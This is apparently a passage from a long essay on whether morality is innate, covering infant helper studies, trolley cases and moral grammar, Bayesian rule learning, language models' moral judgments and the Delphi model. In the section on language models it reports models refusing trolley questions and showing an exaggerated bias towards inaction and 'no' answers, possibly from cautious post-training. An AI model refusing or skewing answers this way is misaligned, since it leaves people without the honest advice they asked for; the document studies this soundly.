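The direction of the Climber's eyes is not a promising explanation either. In the animations that Schlingloff and her co-authors used, the eyes pointed uphill as the Climber tried to climb, but the infants who watched showed no preference. Hamlin also published her result about the eyes a decade before ManyBabies 4 appeared, so the ManyBabies team is unlikely to have overlooked it.

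Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, offers a more general defence in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). He points out that although the study had many participants, it used only one set of videos, which may have been too fast, for example. Frank thinks that the original finding may have been a false positive, or that the effect is real but nobody knows how to produce it reliably. He wants to keep both explanations open, but admits that the second is discouraging, because many experts had worked together on the design.

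*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with a different show. A toy bear drops its ball, and one rabbit always rolls it back while another always runs off with it. The infants watched at home over a video call and then saw the two rabbits side by side. Of 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit. The result is strong and the experiment was preregistered, but it had no non-social control and again came from Hamlin's group. According to the notes to an interview with her, It's Innate's *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), she has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory but not online. Nobody seems to know why the setting matters so much.

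### Five-day-olds

Even a flawless replication with six-month-olds would not show whether they had learned to prefer helpers. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* by testing infants who were about five days old. Each newborn sat on a parent's lap in a hospital in Catania, Sicily, and watched two animations side by side for two periods of up to a minute. The characters were plain grey balls without faces.

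In Experiment 1, one ball either came up to the other or approached it and then backed away. Experiment 2 was a simplified version of the hill, in which a ball that had twice failed to climb a slope got a push to the top on one side of the screen and a push to the bottom on the other. In the non-social versions, the second ball moved as before but the first one never moved by itself, so there was nobody to help. Each condition had 18 newborns. These are the average looking times in seconds:

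| | Approach or help | Avoid or hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, social | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| Experiment 1, non-social | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| Experiment 2, social | 45.6 | 30.1 |
| Experiment 2, non-social | 31.6 | 37.5 |
| Experiment 3, social | 45.2 | 28.2 |

Experiment 3 was a preregistered repeat of Experiment 2 with new infants. The researchers had planned to repeat the non-social condition too, but Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns, so they completed only the social condition. In all three experiments, 14 of the 18 newborns in the social condition looked longer at the friendlier event. The differences in the non-social conditions were not significant overall.

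Experience is a much less plausible explanation here than in the hill experiment, because it is hard to imagine what a five-day-old could have seen that would teach her about pushing someone up a slope. She has been awake for perhaps a few dozen hours and can't have seen anything like these animations in the womb. People have moved towards her and away from her, but they have come sometimes to feed her and sometimes to prick her heel, so approach has not been reliably pleasant.

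The evidence that the preference exists at all is much thinner. In Experiments 2 and 3 combined, 28 of 36 newborns looked longer at helping, which would happen by chance only about once in 800 tries. But even a result that unlikely to be chance may not replicate, since the original hill result, 26 of 28, was far less likely to arise by chance and 37 laboratories failed to reproduce it. All the newborns also came from one hospital.

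The control condition raises a further doubt. In the first minute of Experiment 2, newborns in the non-social condition looked longer at the ball going down (22.8 seconds against 12.9), but the difference disappeared in the second minute. This condition involved no hindering, so something about the movement itself can attract a newborn's attention for a while. Only the social condition has been tested a second time.

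The newborns' preference also doesn't fit well with older infants' looking times for the same kind of event. In Hamlin's 2015 experiment with the original films, infants watched the first three helping events for an average of 10.8 seconds and the first three hindering events for 10.7. Schlingloff and her co-authors also found almost identical looking times. The older infants saw the events one after the other, and showing them side by side may reveal a preference that this method misses. Otherwise, we would have to suppose that children are born with an interest in helping and lose it within months.

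### Noticing, preferring and judging

Psychologists who write about an innate moral core need evidence that infants can tell helping from hindering, that they prefer helpers, and that they judge helpers to have done right. An infant might do the first without the second, or the first two without the third.

The best-supported ability is telling the events apart. The newborns looked longer at one side in the social conditions, so they must have detected some difference between the two. ManyBabies 4 doesn't count against this ability, since an infant may see who helped and still reach for the yellow triangle because of its color. But infants can detect a difference without understanding it as help. When the ball on the slope is pushed to the top, it moves the way it had been trying to go. A newborn who liked to see two things move in the same direction would also look longer at that side, and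 the control would not reveal this, since the first ball there never tries to go anywhere.

The evidence that infants prefer helpers is mixed. Woo and colleagues maintain that the average across all studies, including the failures, still shows a preference for kind characters. They may be right, but an average can't correct for any unpublished negative results, and the largest study found no preference. The evidence suggests that some infants have a modest preference in some versions of the task, but psychologists can't yet say which versions will show it.

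There is very little evidence that infants judge helpers morally. Geraci and colleagues describe their Experiment 1 as clearly non-moral, since there is nothing wrong with backing away from someone, yet newborns responded to it much as they did to helping. They accept that the newborns may have preferred characters who act in line with each other, which would make the preference social rather than moral. The fact that infants are unaffected third parties doesn't show that their preference is moral either. A train passenger may prefer a cheerful stranger to a gloomy one, although neither has done anything to her, without thinking that the gloomy one has behaved badly.

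The most relevant experiments vary what a character intends. Infants in their first year have reportedly preferred someone who tried and failed to help over someone who tried and failed to hinder, and a character who punished a hinderer over one who helped it. These preferences look more like moral judgment because they don't depend only on whether the outcome was good. However, the experiments are complicated, most of the infants were close to a year old or older, and ManyBabies 4 did not test these effects. Other results suggest otherwise. Hamlin cites an experiment by her own group in which infants preferred characters who harmed individuals unlike the infants themselves, which is a recognisable human preference but hardly a moral one.

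A moral judgment of someone should also survive a small inconsistency. An adult who saw someone help four times and hinder once would still think better of that person than of someone who had hindered every time. Woo and her co-authors tested whether infants' judgments are this stable by showing 48 more infants a version in which one rabbit behaved differently on its last turn. The infants spent 54% of their looking time on the more helpful rabbit, which was not significantly more than half, although another analysis of the same data did find a preference. A third group, which saw the odd action first, showed no preference.

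### How much infant studies can support

In 2026, McMillan and colleagues reviewed ten years of ManyBabies and gave reasons for caution about other infant findings too. Only one of the consortium's first four projects clearly confirmed the expected effect, that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies. The other three, including the one on what toddlers expect of an ignorant bear, produced null results or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

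Even the successful project gives nativists little support. Its recordings were in North American English, and infants growing up hearing that dialect showed a stronger preference than infants learning other languages. An effect can therefore be real and appear early but still depend partly on what the infant has heard.

The uncertainty about what a longer look means is a particular problem for the research on helping. Psychologists interpreted longer looks at the rotating screen as surprise, but longer looks at helping as liking. If longer looks at helping were also a sign of surprise, that could mean newborns expect people to hinder each other. This is not very plausible, but looking times alone can't rule it out.

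Reaching for a character seems easier to interpret, but ManyBabies 4 used that measure and found no preference for helpers. McMillan and colleagues, who include Hamlin and Frank, say it is difficult to tell whether the null result was due to the phenomenon, the method or something else, such as the pandemic. The result therefore doesn't refute the idea of an innate moral core, but nativists can't treat that idea as an established fact about infants. They have a stronger case when they argue from how infants respond to hidden objects or to the goals of agents.

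The evidence that infants prefer helpers to hinderers is uncertain, so it is only a weak reason to think that a machine needs something innate before it can learn morality. That uncertainty doesn't show that data alone are enough. The proposal that people have an innate moral grammar is a separate argument for nativism, and it relies mainly on the judgments of people old enough to try to explain them.

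## Trolley judgments and the claim of an innate moral grammar

A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead, and most people think she may pull it. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong, although it would also kill one person and save five. Philosophers have discussed such cases since the 1960s, and the difference in people's answers is easy to reproduce. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about 65% of participants judged the sacrifice appropriate in the switch case and 27% in the footbridge case, and younger and older adults did not differ significantly.

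The legal scholar John Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser have argued that judgments like these reveal an innate *moral grammar*. People treat harm used as a means differently from harm that is a side effect, and acts differently from omissions, even in strange new cases. Yet they usually can't state the principle they are following. When Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues tested thousands of people online in 2007, most of those asked to justify their different answers to two trolley cases gave no adequate reason. Parents don't teach these distinctions, and few could put them into words, so the argument is that the principles must come from the learner, as Chomsky said of grammar. *Mentalist theory of ethics and law* describes the goal as finding principles that generate moral judgments, belong specifically to moral thought and are the same across the species.

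### Means, ends and side effects

Mikhail spelled out what such a grammar would have to do. A trolley story doesn't label anything as a means or a side effect, so the listener has to work this out. In his account, the mind puts the events in order, identifies what causes what, marks some effects as good and others as bad, and then infers what the agent intends. It assumes that she intends the good effects and not the bad ones, unless a bad effect is necessary to reach her goal.

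The result is a kind of tree. The trunk runs from the agent's movement through each necessary step to her goal, and side effects branch off it:

- In the switch case, the trunk is "she pulls the switch, the trolley turns, the five survive". The trolley hitting the one man is a branch. If he jumped clear, her plan would still work.
- In the footbridge case, the trunk is "she pushes the man, the trolley hits him, the trolley stops, the five survive". If he jumped clear, the plan would fail.

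The grammar then applies rules to the tree. Two of them prohibit intentional killing and intentional battery, meaning harmful contact without consent. A third, the *principle of double effect*, permits an act with a bad effect if the agent intends that effect neither as a means nor as an end, the good outweighs the bad, and there is no better alternative. This principle permits pulling the switch but not pushing the man.

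The loop case tests this analysis more strictly. The side track curves back to the main one, so the trolley will still reach the five unless something on the loop stops it. In one version, a man's body stops the trolley, which makes him a means. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and the man merely happens to be standing in front of the object. In the 2007 study, 56% of people permitted turning the trolley in the first version and 72% in the second. The difference is in the direction Mikhail predicted, but even in the first version most people allowed the bystander to use the man as a means.

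Physical contact also matters. Joshua Greene and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 31% of people approved of pushing the man off the bridge, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control, even though both actions use him equally as a means. When Bence Bago and colleagues repeated these experiments in 45 countries, the effect of physical force appeared in every group of cultures. The evidence that physical force interacts with intention was inconclusive outside the West. Greene attributes people's reluctance to push to an emotional reaction to direct violence. Nativists could add a rule about force to the grammar, but the grammar explains less with each rule they add to fit people's answers.

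### How poor the moral stimulus is

Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, agrees that a good poverty argument would make a very strong case for moral nativism, but thinks that nobody has found one. He discusses Dwyer's version, which concerns the difference between moral rules, such as not hitting people, and conventional ones, such as not wearing pyjamas to school. Children show some grasp of it between the ages of two and three. Dwyer points out that parents don't explain the difference and that they punish violations of both kinds.

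Prinz replies that parents teach children the difference between moral and conventional rules by enforcing them differently. They tend to enforce moral rules with displays of power and appeals to rights, and conventional rules with reasoning and appeals to social order. Classmates teach the difference too, by teasing a child who wears pyjamas but getting angry at one who starts fights. Adults also tell children not to harm others, which covers many wrongs they have never encountered, such as embezzlement. Prinz challenges nativists to name one moral inference that children make without enough instruction to have learned it.

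The trolley cases look like possible evidence for an innate moral grammar, because the bystander's action kills someone in both, so "don't harm others" can't distinguish them. However, the evidence comes mostly from adults with decades of moral experience, so nativists can't argue that these judgments appear early in life, as they do for knowledge of objects.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny disputes the premise that children lack the relevant experience. In his view, adults organise the world in which children learn about right and wrong. They tell stories with villains, gossip about neighbours and argue in front of children about who was to blame. Moral principles are also less hidden than grammatical ones, because people give reasons for their moral judgments and sometimes change them in response to other people's reasons, which rarely happens with judgments about grammar.

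These are good reasons to think that the moral stimulus is richer than Dwyer and Mikhail suppose. But everyday moral talk may not contain the evidence a child needs to distinguish intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. A child who hears "I didn't mean to" learns to distinguish intended harm from accidents. The man on the side track does not die by accident, since the bystander knows that the trolley will hit him. Linguists have searched recorded speech to children for the decisive yes/no questions. A similar search for talk about harm that someone foresaw but didn't intend would help to settle this part of the dispute.

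### Learning a narrow rule from examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues gave a more precise empiricist answer in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They argue that a child could learn to treat acts and omissions differently by ordinary statistical reasoning, even if nobody ever mentioned the difference.

Suppose a child is learning what a rule prohibits. A narrow, *act-based* rule forbids her to bring about a certain outcome, while a broad rule also forbids her to let it happen. If every violation she hears about is an act, both rules fit the evidence. But if the broad rule were correct, she would probably have heard about some omissions too, so their absence favors the narrow rule. A nativist who concludes that experience can't decide between the rules because both fit overlooks this evidence.

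The *size principle* makes this exact. If a rule covers some number of kinds of case, and the examples are a random sample of its violations, then

P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of kinds)ⁿ

where n is the number of examples. Let the narrow rule cover 4 kinds of case, all of them acts, and the broad rule cover those 4 and 4 kinds of omission. Each example of an act has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one, so it favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1. Five such examples favour it by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The same reasoning applies to a friend who rolls a die out of sight and calls out five numbers, none above four. The die probably has four sides rather than eight.

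A learner who started with no preference would now be 97% confident in the narrow rule. One who had thought the broad rule ten times more likely would still favour the narrow rule, by 3.2 to 1. Nichols's *Rational rules* also covers how people come to believe that whatever a system of rules doesn't forbid is allowed. A learner who believes this and settles on the narrow rule would conclude that omissions are permitted.

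The experiments fit this account. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about them, explains that participants saw examples in which someone's action caused a bad outcome. The participants extended the rule to similar acts, but did not think a person broke it by failing to prevent the outcome.

But the effect was stronger than the size principle alone predicts. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough for people to infer an act-based rule. With the numbers above, one example gives odds of only 2 to 1. People therefore seem to expect rules to be act-based before they see any examples, as a nativist would predict.

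Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learned this expectation from other rules, by forming an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what rules tend to be like. Similarly, someone who opens several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only one colour needs to see just one marble from the next bag to infer the colour of the rest. In a test of this idea, participants who had first learned three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome were more likely to read a new rule as prohibiting this too than participants who had first learned three act-based rules. The bias therefore responds to evidence, although an innate bias could do so too.

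The calculation also depends on how people choose their examples. Suppose the true rule is the broad one, but people comment on each kind of omission only a tenth as often as on each kind of act, perhaps because failures to act are harder to notice. Then 10 out of 11 examples would be acts even under the broad rule. If a learner knew this, five examples of acts would favour the narrow rule by only about 1.6 to 1. To learn an act-based rule as quickly as Nichols and his co-authors suppose, children must either hear about omissions fairly often when a rule forbids them, or fail to allow for how rarely people mention them.

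### Where the candidate rules come from

Nativists can accept all of this and still ask how the learner came to compare those two rules. The size principle describes how learners choose between hypotheses, not how they form them. A learner who couldn't distinguish doing something from letting it happen could never consider a rule based on that difference. The adults in these experiments had been making the distinction all their lives, so the results show how people choose among rules they can already formulate, not how a child comes to formulate them. Cain's objection that the rational constructivists haven't said where a child's hypotheses come from applies here too.

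An empiricist can reply that the concepts behind these rules need not be moral. A child who understands that agents have goals, and that they cause some events and merely watch others, can form both rules without a special moral faculty. The evidence that infants understand goals is fairly good, though whether they learn this is still an open question. The moral nativist is then defending innate knowledge of agents rather than an innate moral grammar, which is a real concession.

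The Bayesian account also only partly solves the original puzzle. Pulling a switch and pushing a man are both acts, so an act-based rule forbids both or neither. To separate them, the learner would need a still narrower rule against harm that someone intends as a means or an end. The size principle could favour that rule in the same way if nearly every wrong a child hears about is intended. But the experiments on act-based rules compare producing an outcome with allowing it, so they don't show that people learn to distinguish means from side effects in this way.

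### What language models say about trolleys

Language models give the usual pattern of answers, and have done for some time. *A moral Turing test* found it in two GPT-3.5 models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five newer models, three times each, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the majority verdicts on the three trolley cases were:

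| | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| GPT-5.5 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permissible | Not permissible | Permissible |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Permissible | Not permissible | Permissible |

The models agree on the switch, mostly reject the push and split on the loop, much as people do. Turning on reasoning changed 1% to 9% of each model's verdicts across the 100 scenarios.

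The models' explanations are less like people's. Claude rejected the push because it would use the stranger as a mere means, and distinguished this from redirecting an existing threat. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek gave similar reasons. The case for moral grammar begins with people who make the distinction but can't explain it, whereas these models explain it in philosophical terms. Madur warns that the classic cases are almost certainly in all five models' training data, so the models may be repeating the philosophers' consensus. If so, they were taught the principle explicitly, and their answers aren't evidence of whether anyone could learn it without being taught.

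The answers can also depend heavily on wording. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* that a reasoning model, o1-mini, approved of pushing the man 40.1% of the time, while GPT-4o never did. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment on four OpenAI models, asking each version of the question 100 times. The original version names the problem without describing it and asks "Should I pull the lever?" Another describes the scene, and a "neutral" one asks whether the act is morally permissible. The table shows how often the models answered "yes":

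| | Switch, original | Switch, described | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

Many of the low figures are due to refusals. For example, o3-mini declined to answer the original footbridge question 86% of the time. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to the switch question even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its perfect score is not evidence of a judgment. With the same prompt and the same version of the model, GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 30% of its answers on 5 March and in 14% nine days later.

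GPT-4o's answers to the described cases show the human pattern more decisively than any others in the table, with 100% for the switch and 0% for the push. But a researcher using only the original wording would have found hardly any difference between the two cases.

### A stronger preference for doing nothing

The other distinction in the nativist argument is between acts and omissions. In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic, less famous dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models usually endorsed inaction (*omission bias*), and did so more strongly than people. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the participants.

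The second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias. It also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so their advice could reverse when the wording did. People did not share this bias. A third study found both biases in the models again, using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people showed neither bias in those dilemmas.

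GPT-4o, one of the models tested, almost always approves of diverting the trolley when the question describes the scene. Diverting the trolley is an action that kills someone, so a model with a strong omission bias might be expected to reject doing so. The dilemmas differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the different answers is that GPT-4o's training data included people's opinions about the trolley and no similar guide to the other dilemmas.

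Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. PsyPost reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, did not. If this is right, the models' exaggerated preference for inaction does not come directly from predicting text. It may come from post-training that rewards caution. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and a pretrained model may appear unbiased because its answers are erratic.

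People sometimes have a good reason to prefer inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore asked about each of 218 situations in two ways. In one situation, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. The first question is whether the driver should tell a waiting friend to put it down. The second is whether the driver should stop the friend, who is about to do so. A model that consistently favors putting the deer down will answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer alive in the first case and dead in the second.

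| | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

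The larger model in each family had less omission bias. Prompting the models to state a moral principle before they answered also reduced it on average, while prompting them to argue against their first answer increased it. The rates are higher than for ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues selected situations on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was 30% on these situations and about 12% on the ones they left out.

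No people took this test, so it can't show whether the models are more biased than we are. Calling the pattern a bias also assumes it is a mistake. If moral grammar includes a rule that doing harm is worse than allowing it, a person who follows that rule will also sometimes choose inaction both times.

### Separating the judgment from the word "no"

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined the shifting answers more closely, using 20 dilemmas, many of them from Cheung's materials, and 1.35 million trials on ten models. A model that says "no" may be rejecting the action, but it may also favour the word "no" or whichever option comes last. Huang varied these factors separately. If a model supports an action 70% of the time when "yes" means support, but 30% when "no" means support, the difference of 0.4 measures its bias towards "yes", and on average it favours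 neither course.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest overall pull towards "no", at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. After Huang separated out these effects, the model showed no clear tendency to reject actions. GPT-5.6-Luna had an overall pull of only −0.08, but when the options had neutral labels such as "A" and "B", it still showed a strong tendency to give the affirmative verdict (+0.42).

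The models still seem to have fairly stable judgments. When they answered in their own words, they chose one course in 97.5% of cases, and these choices matched their separate ratings of the two courses well (median correlation 0.87). So Cheung and her co-authors' yes-or-no result shows a real fault in a moral adviser, but it is not good evidence that models have no moral views to measure.

### A test with new cases

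*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) avoided familiar stories by using GPT-4 to write new ones from a plan. In one, an architect called Noor has to decide whether to renovate a park. The versions vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable, and whether it results from acting or failing to act. Both people and models judged harm less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect. Neither showed a clear difference between acts and omissions, which fits poorly with the claim that this distinction is a fixed part of human moral judgment.

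This is better evidence than any number of trolley problems, because the models couldn't have memorised the answers. It suggests that they had learned something general about means and side effects. But GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish the two when it wrote the stories, so the researchers had to generate the two structures separately. More importantly, even with new stories, a model can still draw on what it has read about intentions and blame, in philosophy and elsewhere. A nativist can argue that the model learned the results of an innate moral grammar from the people who wrote the text.

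To address this, researchers would have to control the training text as well as the questions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* does this for grammar with an ablation experiment that removes the decisive sentences. A moral version could work as follows:

1. Remove every discussion of trolleys and double effect from a training corpus. In a second copy, also remove ordinary passages that contrast intended harm with harm that someone merely foresaw.
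2. Train one model on each copy and one on the full text.
3. Write new dilemmas in matched sets, in which small edits turn a side effect into a means, an act into an omission, or a push into the press of a button.
4. Give the same dilemmas to people and to all three models, balance the wording, and let everyone answer in their own words.

If the model trained on the second copy still judged harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect, that would show that a learner can acquire the distinction without direct evidence for it and without built-in moral principles. Mikhail could then no longer claim that only an innate grammar could supply the distinction. If only the model trained on the full text did so, today's models would appear to have learned their trolley answers from philosophers.

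The filtering would be hard, because court records, novels and newspapers are full of people explaining what they did and didn't intend. A fair comparison with children would also limit the corpus to about 100 million words, and the BabyLM models trained on that much seem to have learned very little about the world. If a model can't predict what happens to a man in front of a trolley, its judgment about whether it is wrong to push him there would not be very informative.

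## Delphi and the moral judgments of later language models

The most direct attempt to teach a machine everyday morality was Delphi, a language model released in October 2021 by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The institute trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgments by ordinary people. Visitors to its website could type in an action, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", and get a short verdict ("It's rude"). *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) explains how Delphi was built, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adds comparisons with newer models.

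### How Delphi learned

The team started from a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that had already been trained further on common-sense questions. They wanted a model with some knowledge of the world because moral verdicts depend on it. For example, to see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, one has to know that electricity can injure the child.

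They then trained it on the Norm Bank, which merges four existing collections. Social Chemistry is by far the largest. Crowdworkers created it by reading everyday situations, many of them from Reddit forums and an advice column, and writing rules of thumb such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The other three contain, respectively, clear-cut moral scenarios, short stories with a good and a bad action, and social media posts labelled for prejudice.

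Delphi handles two main kinds of question:

- In free-form mode it receives an action or a question about one. It labels the action good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a phrase such as "It's rude".
- In yes/no mode it receives a statement that may contain a judgment, such as "women cannot be scientists", and has to agree or disagree ("No, women can").

A program generated many of the yes/no examples by reversing rules written by crowdworkers. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi had to reject.

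### What the scores measure

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the right judgment 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen, while GPT-3, an OpenAI model with no training on the Norm Bank, managed 60.2%. Both figures are averages over the two kinds of question, but they measure different things. The 92.8% is the share of Delphi's phrases that crowdworkers found plausible, and the 60.2% is how often GPT-3 picked the right label. This table compares the two models on labels alone:

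| | Free-form, three labels | Free-form, two labels | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-3, shown 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3, shown none | 41.7% | 52.3% | 68.1% |
| Always the commonest label | 40.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% |

The middle column combines "good" and "discretionary". Delphi's lead is, if anything, larger than the published comparison shows, but Delphi got the finer distinction wrong about one time in five.

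The results of Jiang and colleagues give some reason to doubt their conclusion that a model learns little morality from ordinary text and needs explicit teaching. Thirty examples raised GPT-3's scores by 14 to 17 points on the two easier measures, though that is too few to teach anyone morality. A version of Delphi trained on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, about 1,400 judgments, reached 86.9%, compared with 93.2% for the version trained on all of it. Those 1,400 judgments can have covered only a tiny part of everyday life. It seems more likely that the model had already learned a good deal about morality from ordinary text, and that the examples mainly taught it what kind of answer to give.

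GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples, still well below Delphi. But Delphi, unlike GPT-4, was trained to match how these crowdworkers label, so the gap doesn't only reflect a difference in moral competence.

### When a phrase changes the verdict

Delphi was good at adjusting to added context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Both Delphi and GPT-3 rated mowing the lawn at night negatively, but only Delphi rated it acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi was right on 88.7% of 259 such situations written by the researchers. GPT-3 scored 75.4% with three examples and, oddly, 72.6% with thirty. Delphi's published lead of 16.1 points is measured against the lower GPT-3 score.

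Other additions misled Delphi. The researchers give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example where it makes a mistake that people rarely make. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they also admitted that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Carnegie Council found that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but not spending $15 billion. Nautilus reports that it rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable.

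A pleasant phrase such as "creates jobs" may have made Delphi's verdict more positive, much as the short distance inclined models towards recommending a walk to the car wash. People treat some considerations as decisive, but a model trained mostly on ordinary cases has seldom had to, and few crowdworkers had reason to explain that creating jobs doesn't excuse genocide.

The team tried two repairs, the first of which was to add more data. They took about 78,000 queries from the public website, many about race and gender, and had people correct Delphi's answers. They then tested the original and retrained models on 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The original Delphi rejected 1.3% of these and the retrained one 0.7%.

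The second repair added rules. A program splits the situation into parts, applies ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert (one is "do not kill") alongside Delphi's own verdicts, and searches for the most consistent overall judgment. This raised accuracy on deliberately provocative questions by 3.7 points but lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0 points. The rules therefore helped slightly on questions the training examples didn't cover well, and the first repair suggests that better-chosen examples can also fill some of those gaps.

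### The objection from averaging

When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi's rejections fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. So some of the apparent prejudice may have been a report that poor people are denied their rights in practice. It is hard to tell whether a verdict describes the world, describes what people think of it or prescribes what the reader should think.

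In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues centre their criticism on Delphi's confusion of typical opinion with correct opinion. A first version of the paper, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), appeared within weeks of Delphi's release. They argue that the Norm Bank at best records what its crowdworkers, who were overwhelmingly white and American, thought at one time. That could be useful as a survey. But Delphi also judges new situations, and "it's wrong" is a claim about what people ought to do, whatever Delphi's makers intended.

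Talat and colleagues deny that averaging people's judgments works for moral questions as it does for some factual ones. When a crowd at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the mean came very close because there was a correct answer to estimate. In some parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those views as moral common sense. Majorities once accepted slavery too, and opinion changed because people argued with them, but nobody can argue with Delphi, and no particular person is responsible for its output.

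The mathematics of training supports part of this objection. Talat and colleagues presume that Delphi learned by minimizing

L = −Σ log p(verdict | situation)

where the sum covers all the examples. Suppose 100 people judge one situation, and 60 call it wrong while 40 call it okay. L is then lowest, at about 67, when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6. If it were 99% sure of "wrong", L would be about 185. Training therefore rewards the model for learning how divided people are. The disagreement disappears afterwards, when the website prints only the likelier verdict, so the result is closer to a majority vote than to an average. Printing "60% of our annotators would call this wrong" would fix that, but it would not change who the annotators were.

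Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is meant to describe moral opinion, not to prescribe anything, and that they release the Norm Bank without endorsing its verdicts. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to find the patterns in people's morality by collecting many people's judgments of many cases. They argue that starting from other people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from rules, which someone must choose. They accept that this method inherits shared prejudices. Rawls later held that principles of justice must also correct common opinion, and the team presents its built-in rules as a step in that direction.

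This is a fair defence of Delphi as a research instrument, and the journal version also states that Delphi predicts the judgments of US participants. The defence is weaker for the public website, which displayed "It's okay" without indicating whose opinion that was, at least until the institute added disclaimers a few days after the launch.

Rawls's proposal is neutral on the origin of morality. Jiang and colleagues cite Mikhail's and Hauser's studies as earlier, small-scale attempts to carry it out, and Mikhail and Hauser concluded from those studies that people have an innate moral grammar.

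The objection applies to newer models in a different form. *Governing AI through character* calls it "moral compression" when a company turns many conflicting moral views into a short list of principles or a score that it can train on. The principles behind a commercial chatbot may come from a few employees, whereas Delphi's verdicts came from crowdworkers.

### Advice that readers prefer

General-purpose models now give moral judgments without a Norm Bank, although their post-training usually includes human ratings, some of which involve moral judgments. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) found that models tended to agree with people when the right choice was clear. In ambiguous cases, most models were uncertain, but a few large commercial models shared definite preferences.

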